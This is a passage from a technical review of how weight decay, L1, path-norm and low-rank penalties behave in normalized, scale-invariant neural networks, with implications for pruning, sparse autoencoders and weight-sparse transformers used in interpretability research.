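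The condition can also be written as η/‖w‖² ≤ 2/ρ, which is an upper limit on the effective learning rate under gradient descent. In the example the limit is 0.1, and halving the weights has the same effect on stability as quadrupling the learning rate. For scale-invariant weights, these spikes are therefore learning-rate effects, although the paper presents them as a separate mechanism and users cannot see the danger in the schedule they set.

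In a small transformer, the direction of greatest curvature lay mostly in the feed-forward weights. Exempting those weights from decay reduced the number of spikes, and in the 187-million-parameter model it also lowered the training loss. These results are harder to interpret because feed-forward weights are not individually scale-invariant and the models used AdamW, so the limit does not apply exactly. The exemption lets the weights grow, which lowers their effective learning rate. Lowering the learning rate of those weights while keeping the decay would show whether the lower effective rate explains the reduced spikes and loss.

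### Adapting to new tasks

Training loss may not reflect some benefits of weight decay. Han and colleagues studied plasticity, which they measure by how well a pretrained model performs a task after further training on it. They pretrained models with different amounts of decay, then trained each one further on six sets of reasoning problems with worked solutions. The amount of decay that worked best for these tasks was usually higher than the amount that minimized pretraining loss.

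| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The conflict between pretraining loss and performance after further training was clearest in the model trained longest. Its pretraining loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but both versions with stronger decay did noticeably better after further training. Only three or four decay values were available for this model and for the 4-billion-parameter one, so the best values for both are rough estimates.

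These experiments changed only the decay, so they show that it caused the improvement, but not whether it acted through the effective learning rate. At AdamW's equilibrium, this rate is proportional to √(ηλ), so raising the decay λ from 0.1 to 1.0 makes it about 3.2 times as high. Han and colleagues also combined three learning rates with three decay values, and higher decay helped at every learning rate. But higher decay raises the effective rate at any given learning rate, so the same pattern would appear if decay acted only through the effective rate.

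Other evidence suggests that the learning rate matters at least somewhat. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ordinary schedules, which lower the learning rate during pretraining, with one that keeps it constant after warmup. Models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after further training if their learning rate had never fallen, even though the ordinary schedules could give better results straight after pretraining. Changing only the learning rate therefore produced the same trade-off as strong weight decay. The paper attributes it to flatter minima, regions where the loss changes little when the weights move.

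Weight decay could still have a separate effect, for example by lowering the rank of the attention products. To test this, researchers could pretrain models with different decay but the same effective learning rate, as Liu and colleagues did, and then train them further on new tasks. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss, and say that runs with matching losses may differ in their weights, internal representations and performance on other tasks.

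Two models can have the same average loss and still make very different predictions. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 in one sentence and 0.2 in another, and a second model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 0.916. This cannot happen in an exactly scale-invariant network if the two models' weights have the same direction at every step, because the models then compute the same function. In an ordinary transformer, the predictions could still differ in this way even when the two loss curves agree to within 0.0025.

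## Does an L1 penalty also lose its effect under normalization?

An L2 penalty on scale-invariant weights affects the function only by changing the effective learning rate, because the penalty's gradient is parallel to the weights. An L1 penalty, the usual choice for sparse weights, can also be brought arbitrarily close to zero by shrinking the weights, without changing the function. But its gradient usually has a component perpendicular to the weights, so it can still change the function during training.

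### The lowest penalty is still zero

Under batch normalization, the example neuron's incoming weights can shrink from (3, 4) to (0.0006, 0.0008) without changing the function, lowering their L1 penalty from 7 to 0.0014. As with L2, the penalized loss has no usable minimum. In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) make the same point about shrinking the filters of image classifiers (the weights of their convolutional neurons) and conclude that batch normalization is "not compatible" with L1 or L2 penalties.

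### The sideways part of the gradient

Where no weight is zero, the gradient of ‖w‖₁ is sign(w), a vector of +1s and −1s. Since sign(w)·w = ‖w‖₁, the part of this gradient that points along w is (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂²)·w. Subtracting it leaves the sideways part,

sign(w) − (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂²)·w.

For w = (0.6, 0.8), the part of the L1 norm's gradient perpendicular to w is (1, 1) − 1.4·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12). Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so this part shrinks the smaller weight and grows the larger one.

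The part along w shrinks both weights at the same time. A full L1 step of size 0.1 gives (0.5, 0.7), so the smaller weight is now 71% of the larger one instead of 75%. Six such steps give (0, 0.2). An L2 penalty never changes these proportions.

The sideways part is also the gradient of a sparsity measure, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to a factor. By the quotient rule, the gradient of the ratio is

sign(w)/‖w‖₂ − ‖w‖₁·w/‖w‖₂³,

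which is the sideways part divided by ‖w‖₂. For n weights, the ratio ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √n, when all have the same size. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change it.

### The penalty weakens as the weights shrink

Write w = r·ŵ again, where r is the length of w, and let s be the sideways part, which depends only on the direction ŵ. The gradient of the loss is ∇L(ŵ)/r and is entirely sideways. A sideways movement turns a vector of length r by an angle proportional to 1/r, so under gradient flow

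dŵ/dt = −(1/r)·(∇L(ŵ)/r + λs) = −(1/r²)·(∇L(ŵ) + λr·s).

The direction of the weights therefore moves downhill on the loss plus λr times the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where r = ‖w‖₂. With λ = 0.01, the penalty strength λr is 0.1 when the weights have length 10 and 0.01 when they have length 1. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which reduces its influence relative to the loss.

Under gradient flow, the length falls at the rate λ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This is at least λ, so the weights would reach zero in a finite time, whereas an L2 penalty shrinks them exponentially and never gets there. The finite steps of real training also lengthen the weights, as they do under an L2 penalty. With g for the length of the gradient at ŵ and k for the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the two effects balance at

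r = ∛(ηg²/(2λk)).

If g and k stay the same, making λ eight times as large halves this length, so the penalty strength λr rises only fourfold.

As the weight norm r shrinks, the L1 penalty weakens only relative to the loss. The penalty alone rotates the weight vector at a speed proportional to λ/r, which increases as r decreases. An L1 penalty can keep changing the function even when the network fits its training data almost perfectly and the loss gradient nearly vanishes.

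### Adam, proximal steps and factored weights

If the L1 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides both gradients by the same running measure of gradient size, so their relative strength still depends on the length of the weights. But Adam uses a separate measure for each weight, so weights with small gradients are pulled more strongly towards zero, and the sideways part no longer follows the ratio exactly. If the optimizer instead subtracts ηλ·sign(w) directly, as AdamW does with weight decay, the penalty no longer weakens relative to the loss, because the length of Adam's steps hardly depends on ‖w‖, as in van Laarhoven's analysis.

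A proximal step applies the soft-threshold rule after each gradient step, reducing the magnitude of every weight by ηλ, or setting the weight to zero if its magnitude is at most ηλ. With plain gradient descent, this leaves the relative strength at λ‖w‖₂ but produces exact zeros. Without the proximal step, small weights keep jumping across zero by about ηλ, and these jumps grow relative to the weights as the weights shrink.

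| Method | Strength of the sideways pull relative to the loss |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty with plain gradient descent or proximal steps | proportional to λ‖w‖₂ |
| L1 penalty in the loss, with Adam | roughly proportional to λ‖w‖₂ |
| L1 decay applied directly, with Adam | proportional to λ |
| Penalty on the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | proportional to λ |
| Weight decay on factors u and v, with w = u·v | no sideways pull |

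The result in the last row holds even though an L2 penalty on factors has the same minima as an L1 penalty on their product. If the products are scale-invariant, so are the factors, because multiplying all the factors by c multiplies every product by c². Weight decay on the factors therefore changes only their effective learning rate.

Batch normalization follows the convolutional layers of the ResNet-18, so neither version of the penalized loss has a usable minimum for those layers. The theorem that the two versions have matching minima therefore cannot explain the sparsity that Ziyin and Wang found. The factoring probably contributes to it. The gradient with respect to u is v times the gradient with respect to the product, so products near zero change slowly and tend to stay near zero. Plain L1 training was one of the methods that produced much denser networks at the same accuracy.

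### Experiments in normalized networks

Outmezguine and Levi (2024), in *Decoupled Weight Decay for Any p Norm*, tested a family of penalties that includes L1 and L2. After each Adam step, they divide every weight by

1 + ηλ|w|^(p−2).

With p = 2, the divisor is the same for all weights, so only the length of the weight vector changes. With any smaller p, the divisor is larger for small weights, so the vector's direction changes too. The case p = 1 corresponds to an L1 penalty. With ηλ = 0.1 and no step from the loss, it changes the weights from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.51, 0.71).

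They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small character-level language model, NanoGPT, on Shakespeare, without decaying biases or normalization parameters. Among networks within 2% of AdamW's best accuracy, across all values of p, the sparsest ResNet-18 had 94.4% of its weights at zero and the sparsest NanoGPT had 89.9%. Values of p below 1 gave the sparsest networks, and values between 1 and 2 gave the most accurate ones.

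These penalties thus produce sparse networks even with normalization. The ResNet-18 is the better test of this, because most matrices in a model like NanoGPT are not scale-invariant. But sparsity doesn't require a penalty that changes the direction of the weights. Training with AdamW and repeatedly removing the smallest weights gave 94.2% accuracy in a ResNet-18 with at least 90% of its weights at zero, compared with 93.8% for the new penalties. In NanoGPT at 95% sparsity, the new penalties were more accurate, at 55.9% compared with 54.2%.

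The sparsity of an L1-trained network also depends on the optimizer and the random starting weights. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) finds that the share of weights smaller than 0.00001 varies with both. Researchers could isolate the effect of the sideways pull by comparing an L1 run with an unpenalized run that has the same effective learning rate, as Liu and colleagues did for weight decay.

### Penalizing the ratio directly

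A penalty on ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ avoids both problems of the L1 penalty, because shrinking the weights neither lowers it nor weakens it relative to the loss. An L1 penalty on weights held at length 1 has the same effect. Ye and colleagues mention this remedy, which a reviewer suggested, but warn that it makes optimization harder.

*DeepHoyer* (Yang, Wen and Li, 2019) penalizes the square of the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ for each layer. Descent on this penalty shrinks weights whose magnitude is below ‖w‖₂²/‖w‖₁ and enlarges the others. For the weights (0.6, 0.8), the threshold is 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71, so 0.6 shrinks and 0.8 grows. After training, the method removes the weights close to zero and trains the rest a little further. AlexNet, an older image classifier, kept its original accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7% of its weights.

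AlexNet has no batch normalization. In a network that does, the ratio for a whole layer can fall without any change in the function the network computes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8). The squared ratio of the layer's L1 norm to its L2 norm is 2.8²/2 = 3.92. Dividing the second neuron's weights by 100 lowers it to about 2.00, but batch normalization keeps the output the same. Computing the ratio separately for each neuron would prevent this.

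For ResNets, Yang, Wen and Li apply the penalty to whole groups of weights, such as filters. When batch normalization follows, rescaling can lower the filter part of this penalty to almost 1 by shrinking all filters but one. Their ResNets still ran faster at a given accuracy than those from earlier pruning methods, so the penalty was useful in practice. But a small filter in such a network may still be important.

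To avoid judging filters by their size, Ye and colleagues put an L1 penalty on the batch-normalization gains and use proximal steps to set some of them to zero. A channel with zero gain has a constant output, so they can remove it and adjust the next layer to compensate. Shrinking the gains and shifts can still bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without changing the network's output, because the next layer can make up for the change. The zeros must therefore come from the training steps, and they depend on the starting scale. With ηλ = 0.001 and no gradient from the loss, a gain of 1 takes 1,000 steps to reach zero, and a gain of 0.01 takes ten.

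### Low-rank decay

The nuclear norm is the matrix counterpart of the L1 norm. If a matrix W has full rank and the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the gradient of its nuclear norm is UVᵀ, which is W with every singular value replaced by 1. A decay step therefore subtracts the same amount from every singular value. Singular values of 0.6 and 0.8 change just as the two weights did, with the smaller one shrinking relative to the larger.

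*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (June 2026) tests this on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. The task was addition modulo 97, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. The model was a two-layer transformer with QK-norm, which makes the query and key matrices scale-invariant.

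The decay step approximates UVᵀ by repeatedly replacing each singular value σ of the normalized matrix with ½σ(3 − σ²), which moves it towards 1. Very small values move slowly. After five rounds, 0.001 reaches only about 0.0076, so the decay shrinks the smallest singular values gradually instead of setting them to zero. The method also scales the step to length ηλ‖W‖, the length of an L2 decay step with the same λ. Low-rank decay therefore turns a matrix at a speed that does not depend on the matrix's length.

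The paper measures stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Stable rank started at about 35 in the query and key matrices. The table shows results for training on 40% of all possible sums.

| | L2 decay | Low-rank decay |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank after 500 steps | about 25 | about 3 |
| Accuracy on new sums within 3,000 steps | below 50% | above 95% |

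Low-rank decay also worked over a wider range of decay strengths and with less training data. These results show that low-rank decay can quickly change the shape of scale-invariant matrices, but they are weaker evidence that this change improved accuracy. The paper acknowledges that it lacks results from multiple random seeds, relies mainly on one task and does not establish that the fall in rank caused the generalization.

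The two penalties also applied to different weights. L2 decay covered all weights except biases and normalization parameters, while low-rank decay covered only the attention and feed-forward matrices. The feed-forward matrices are not individually scale-invariant, so lowering their rank may have helped for reasons unrelated to QK-norm. Applying low-rank decay only to the query and key matrices would test the paper's explanation more directly.

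### Is L2 decay inert after memorization?

The paper argues that once the model has memorized the training set, the loss gradients vanish and L2 decay becomes "inert" because it only shrinks the matrices. If the gradients were exactly zero, the function of a fully scale-invariant network would indeed stop changing. But the usual classification loss never reaches zero, and shrinking the weights enlarges whatever gradient remains. Weight decay pushed the 32-layer network of Li and colleagues away from a perfect fit in this way.

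Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, found that this can happen repeatedly. They trained a small, fully scale-invariant convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.001. At about epoch 200, the network stopped fitting the data. The large gradients then increased the norm of the weights, and the network learned the data again. This cycle repeated throughout training.

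Fixing the length of the weights at epoch 150 eliminated the cycle. With the length fixed at epoch 180 instead, the loss rose once more and then stayed low. Cycles also occurred with Adam and in ordinary networks whose other weights could learn.

These changes don't necessarily improve the function, but some theory suggests that they can. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) show in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* that when gradient descent trains a normalized network with weight decay, the effective learning rate can rise to the edge of instability, where training gradually moves towards flatter regions of the loss. Many researchers believe that solutions in flatter regions generalize better.

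The transformer in the low-rank experiment also had weights that were not scale-invariant. L2 decay on its unembedding limits the model's confidence, which restores some of the gradient. In the paper's results, L2 decay did produce high accuracy on new sums when the decay was strong and the training set was large. The paper also concedes that its argument describes an idealized case and that weight decay can still affect real training indirectly.

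L2 decay may have been too slow for the 3,000-step comparison. The strongest decay in the paper's search was λ = 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.001, that decay alone reduces a matrix's norm by only 14% in 3,000 steps and would take about 14,000 steps to halve it.

Slow generalization under weak penalties also occurs without normalization. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a network without normalization layers on the same task, again with 40% of the sums. L1, L2 and nuclear-norm penalties all led to grokking, and the delay grew as the product of learning rate and penalty strength, ηλ, fell. Their theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). A fair test of whether L2 decay has no effect under QK-norm would therefore have to run for several times 1/(ηλ), where 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps in the example above.

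## Which penalties cannot be met by rescaling, and do they make networks easier to interpret?

L1 and L2 penalties depend on the sizes of the weights, which a network can often change without changing its function. One remedy is to penalize something that rescaling cannot change, such as the number of nonzero weights. The other is to put the weights into a standard form before measuring their sizes, for example by rescaling each neuron so that its incoming weight vector has length 1.

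### Measures that rescaling cannot change

Multiplying a weight by a positive number keeps a zero weight at zero and a nonzero weight nonzero, so rescaling does not change the number of nonzero weights. The scaling that normalization layers permit does not change it either. But gradient descent cannot minimize this count directly, because the count stays constant as a weight shrinks and drops only when the weight reaches zero.

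The path norm does have a slope, and it also limits how far the function can change. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) compare two settings of the same ReLU network's weights, where no weight is positive in one setting and negative in the other. They prove that the two settings' outputs differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their route products, multiplied by the largest input value (or by 1 if all inputs are smaller). The result covers convolutions, pooling, skip connections and batch normalization, but not attention, so it does not apply to transformers.

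Another option is to penalize the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ of each neuron's incoming weights, but this ratio measures only how evenly the neuron spreads its weight over its inputs. Shrinking the neuron's outgoing weight doesn't lower the ratio, so the penalty does nothing to switch off useless neurons.

### How rescaling changes what pruning removes

Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, is risky because equivalent networks can lose different weights. For example, three equivalent versions of the two-neuron network 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) all give −0.6 for the input (1, 1), but pruning removes a different weight from each.

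| Version | Smallest nonzero weight | What remains without it | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) | 0.2 | −2·ReLU(x₁) | −2 |
| 1·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) | 0.6 | 1·ReLU(0.8x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) | −1.2 |
| 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 0.02·ReLU(100x₁) | −0.02 | 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) | 1.4 |

Gonon and colleagues instead rank each weight by its path magnitude. To compute it, they multiply the weights along each route through that weight and add up the absolute values of the products. In the network as first written, the weights 3 and 4 have path magnitudes of 0.6 and 0.8. The weight 0.2 lies on both of their routes, so its path magnitude is 1.4, and the other neuron's two weights have path magnitudes of 2 each. These values are the same in all three versions, so path-based pruning always removes the connection from x₁ to the first neuron. This changes the output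 for (1, 1) by 0.6, the most that the theorem allows.

A large network has too many paths to list, but one forward and one backward pass give the path magnitudes of all its weights, because each equals the weight times the derivative of the path norm with respect to that weight. For a ResNet-18, this took 32 milliseconds, compared with 3 for reading the weights' ordinary magnitudes.

To test the method, Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. In each block, they then multiplied each channel between the two convolutional layers by a factor chosen at random from 1, 128 and 4,096, and adjusted the next layer and the batch normalization so that the network still computed the same function. They chose which weights to remove, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. The table gives the final accuracy, which was 67.7% without pruning.

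| Share of weights removed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 69.0% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Magnitude pruning after rescaling | 68.8% | 68.7% | 63.1% | 57.5% | 15.8% |
| Path-based pruning, with or without rescaling | 68.6% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 67.9% | 66.0% |

The remaining weights restart from the same early values, so the collapse to 15.8% comes entirely from which weights pruning kept. A likely explanation is that the rescaling shrank about two thirds of the second layer's weights in each block, so pruning removed them first. The enlarged weights that fed into them survived but no longer affected the block's output.

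Without the artificial rescaling, magnitude pruning was slightly better at every pruning level. This may be because Gonon and colleagues used training settings that others had tuned for magnitude pruning. Ordinary training evidently left this network's channels at comparable scales, so path-based pruning is mainly useful when the scales are not comparable.

Another old criterion estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight were removed, as half the loss's curvature times the squared weight. Rescaling a weight by c divides the curvature by c², so in theory it doesn't change this estimate either. Gonon and colleagues point out that rescaling does change it when the curvature is approximated with random vectors, the usual method that takes little compute.

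### Fixing the scale first

If each neuron has a standard scale, ordinary magnitudes become comparable between equivalent networks. Suppose we rescale every neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal lengths. All three versions of the two-neuron network then become

1·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 1.41·ReLU(1.41x₁),

and magnitude pruning removes the 0.6 whichever version we started from.

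The standard form is still a choice, and it affects which weights are pruned. With incoming weights of length 1, a neuron might be 0.5·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂). Its smallest weight is the outgoing 0.5, so pruning that weight removes the whole neuron. With an outgoing weight of 1, the same neuron is ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂), and pruning the smallest weight removes only one input. The choice of units causes a similar problem in the lasso. It also matters which lengths are fixed. PathProx fixes the length of each neuron's incoming weights, but Hyperball fixes only the length of each whole matrix, so under Hyperball the weights of neurons in a ReLU layer can still be rescaled against those of the next layer.

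Training can also move the weights towards a standard form gradually. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, adds a penalty on imbalance,

(1/H)·Σ(log nᵢ − log mᵢ)²,

where H is the number of hidden neurons, and nᵢ and mᵢ are the lengths of neuron i's incoming and outgoing weights. (A small constant inside the logarithms avoids taking the logarithm of zero.) The example neuron has lengths 5 and 0.2, so it contributes (log 25)² ≈ 10.4 to the sum. Rescaling by 0.2 makes both lengths 1 and lowers the contribution to zero. Since every function has a balanced version, this penalty excludes no function. It only selects one of the equivalent settings, and "gauge fixing" is the physicists' term for such a selection.

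Terin's description of the penalty as acting only on redundant directions is true of the penalty's value, but the gradient steps that lower it can also change the network's function. The penalty doesn't change when all of a neuron's weights are scaled by the same factor, so its gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and small steps preserve the sum of their squares. Without the loss, these steps would change the example neuron's lengths from 5 and 0.2 to 3.54 each, which would balance the neuron but raise its strength from 1 to 12.5. The loss must therefore keep the function from changing while the penalty rebalances the weights.

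The paper's experiment tests the stability of training, not interpretability. In a network of 20 hidden neurons fitted to a noisy curve, a weak penalty barely changed the validation error (0.516, compared with 0.517 without a penalty), while a strong one raised it to 0.63 on average. The penalty kept training stable at a learning rate of 0.02, where it otherwise became unstable, but the error was higher than that of unpenalized training at lower rates.

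Rescaling the weights directly avoids this side effect because it leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) rescale the weights before training starts. They treat gradient descent on the route products as the ideal and look for the rescaling whose training comes closest to it. The example neuron's route products are 0.6 and 0.8. With weights 3, 4 and 0.2, gradient descent changes these products 626 times as readily in proportion to each other as in the perpendicular direction, where one grows as the other shrinks. In the balanced version, the factor is only 2.

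A ResNet-18 has about 10⁵³ routes, so the algorithm by Lebeurrier and colleagues finds the rescaling without computing the products. On CIFAR-10, rescaling once at the start let a network reach the same accuracy in two-thirds as many epochs. They do not use the method to interpret networks, but their result confirms that the choice of scale has practical effects beyond pruning.

### Sparse autoencoders

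In one popular interpretability tool, fixing the scale is essential. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features. For an activation vector x, it computes a strength fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ) for each feature and reconstructs x as

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

often with a constant vector added. Here eᵢ holds the feature's encoder weights and dᵢ its decoder weights. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …), an L1 penalty on the strengths, so that few features are active at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, note that by mid-2024 these autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of weights.

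As written, the penalty can be reduced by rescaling, like weight decay that covers a matrix but not the gain in front of it. Multiplying eᵢ and bᵢ by 0.01 and dᵢ by 100 for every feature leaves the reconstruction of every input unchanged, but a strength of 2 becomes 0.02 and the penalty falls by 99%. Since nothing limits the decoder weights, rescaling can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero for any sparse autoencoder, even one in which all features are always active.

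There are two standard ways to close the loophole:

- keep every dᵢ at length 1 throughout training;
- replace the penalty with λ·(f₁‖d₁‖₂ + f₂‖d₂‖₂ + …), which includes the length of the decoder weights in the price.

In the example, the first fix rules out a decoder vector of length 100. Under the second, the feature's penalty is 0.02·100 = 2, the same as before. Both fixes select the same functions because f·‖d‖₂ is the strength the feature would have if its decoder vector had length 1.

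Some autoencoders keep only the k largest feature strengths for each input instead of using an L1 penalty. Rescaling can still change which features are kept, though not how many. A feature with a long decoder vector and low strengths can be dropped even if it contributes a lot to the reconstruction. If every decoder vector has length 1, each strength measures the size of that feature's contribution, so the autoencoder keeps the largest contributions.

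A penalty that cannot be met by rescaling still does not guarantee meaningful features. Barez and colleagues list several problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicated features, and features that change with the random seed. These problems can remain after the scale is fixed, because fixing it does not determine which sparse description training finds.

### Weight-sparse transformers

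The best evidence that a restriction rescaling cannot satisfy can make a network easier to interpret comes from the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues. They enforce an L0 constraint by keeping the largest entries of every weight matrix after each AdamW step and setting the rest to zero, with the same fraction kept in each matrix. The limit starts loose and tightens over the first half of training. Gradients still reach the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, including embeddings and biases.

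They chose RMS normalization over layer normalization so that a zero in the residual stream would mean that a channel carries no signal. Layer normalization subtracts the mean over the channels, which would turn the zeros in (0, 0, 3, 1) into −1 before the division, whereas RMS normalization leaves them at zero. They also chose it because they could multiply its gains into the next matrix without changing the number of nonzero weights.

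#### Do the circuits explain anything?

The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task when all other parts were frozen at their average activation. At equal loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model. This comparison somewhat favours sparse models by construction, because every pair of retained parts in a dense matrix counts as connected, but the count still reflects how much a person has to read to understand the circuit.

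The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections in total, including those outside the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit without already knowing the task.

The bracket-counting circuit provides a stronger test, because understanding it led to a prediction. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close only one bracket when it should close two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. However, this circuit is much less isolated. Its six main channels have 283 connections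 to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified description add another 1,217.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, taking about one working day for each. They showed that removing a circuit badly damages performance on its task. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, so this is an unusually good result. But Gao and colleagues concede that freezing the parts outside a circuit at their average activations is a weaker test than replacing them with activations from other real inputs, and that their circuits do not fully pass the stricter test.

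#### What the constraint leaves open

Limiting the number of weights does not restrict how much information each one carries. For example, one channel in the bracket circuit takes one of three values, depending on whether the text is outside a list, inside a list or inside a nested list. A reader must therefore understand how active such a channel is, not just whether it is active.

The selection rule also depends on scale, although the number of nonzero weights does not. Suppose a ReLU layer has two neurons with incoming weights (3, 4) and (2, 1), and the rule keeps the two largest of the four weights. It keeps 3 and 4, and the second neuron loses all its inputs. If we first rescale the first neuron by 0.1, the network still computes the same function, but that neuron's incoming weights become 0.3 and 0.4. The rule then keeps 2 and 1, and the first neuron loses its inputs instead.

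Parts of the method reduce this problem. Multiplying a whole matrix by a positive number doesn't change which weights are kept, because the algorithm ranks weights only within their own matrix. Gao and colleagues also keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel, so the rule cannot disconnect one entirely. Rescaling a single neuron isn't an exact symmetry in their model, because the neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and the model keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each location. But a neuron with large activations needs only small outgoing weights to have a given effect, and the rule may remove those weights first. No experiment has compared this rule with one that ranks weights by their effect on the output.

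Gao and colleagues tried a penalty that approximates the number of nonzero weights, but it did not work as well. The method, from Louizos and colleagues (2018), learns the probability that each weight is switched on and penalizes the expected number of weights in use. It gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity, and strong penalties often switched off all the weights.

#### Cost and follow-up work

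Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect the method to reach the level of the most capable models.

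They propose connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one. In a preliminary test, they trained a new sparse model together with layers that translate between its activations and those of the dense model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect.

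Work in 2026 has looked for better compromises between sparsity and performance, and for stricter tests of interpretability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a model by Drori (2026) that combines a sparse core with a dense output layer and gives up less performance than a fully sparse model. In their own weight-by-weight test, most nonzero weights failed. This result is a useful corrective to the circuit studies, because a model can contain a few very clear circuits while most of its remaining weights are hard to explain simply.

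### Task-specific subnetworks under an ordinary L1 penalty

Restrictions that can be met by rescaling can also produce readable structure. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) used a plain L1 penalty. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons to compute five functions of two binary numbers a and b at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each function had its own group of outputs.

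To see which weights served which task, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each group of outputs changed. Rescaling cannot affect this measurement, since removing a connection has the same effect on the function at any scale. They then scored how specialized the important weights were. A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one task, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. A weight matrix's score is the average over its weights, with more important weights counting for more.

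For the deepest of the three hidden-layer matrices, the median score over 30 runs was 0.277 without a penalty. It was 0.481 with an L1 strength of 1, 0.883 with 5 and 0.874 with 10. (These are the strengths shown in the paper's plots, where 5 corresponds to λ = 1 in training.) The matrix nearest the input stayed much less specialized, as one would expect if all the tasks need similar early processing.

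These results don't conflict with the finding that an L1 penalty can fall almost to zero under normalization, because the network as described has no normalization layers. Rescaling can't reduce its L1 penalty below a positive minimum. For a single route through the network's four weight matrices, whose weights have product p, the inequality used for factored coefficients shows that the four absolute weights sum to at least 4·|p|^(1/4). Halving p lowers this minimum by only 16%, while cutting the route lowers it to zero. The penalty that remains after rescaling therefore depends mainly on whether a connection exists and only weakly on its size. Shi and colleagues average the penalty within each matrix, which changes the factor 4 but not the exponent.

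A small transformer with layer normalization, trained with an L1 penalty, also contained task-specific subnetworks. But the experiment used only one L1 strength and reported no comparison without a penalty, so it cannot show that the penalty caused the specialization. Layer normalization also does not make all of a transformer's matrices scale-invariant.

An L2 penalty with the same coefficient gave larger and less specialized subnetworks in the ReLU network. This agrees with the theory, since after rescaling, an L2 penalty favours dropping whole neurons and has no preference for neurons with few inputs. But part of the difference may come from the L2 penalty being weaker on small weights. At a weight of 0.05, the slope of |w| is 1 and the slope of w² is 0.1, so with equal coefficients the L2 penalty pushes the weight toward zero a tenth as strongly. A fair comparison would tune each penalty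 separately.

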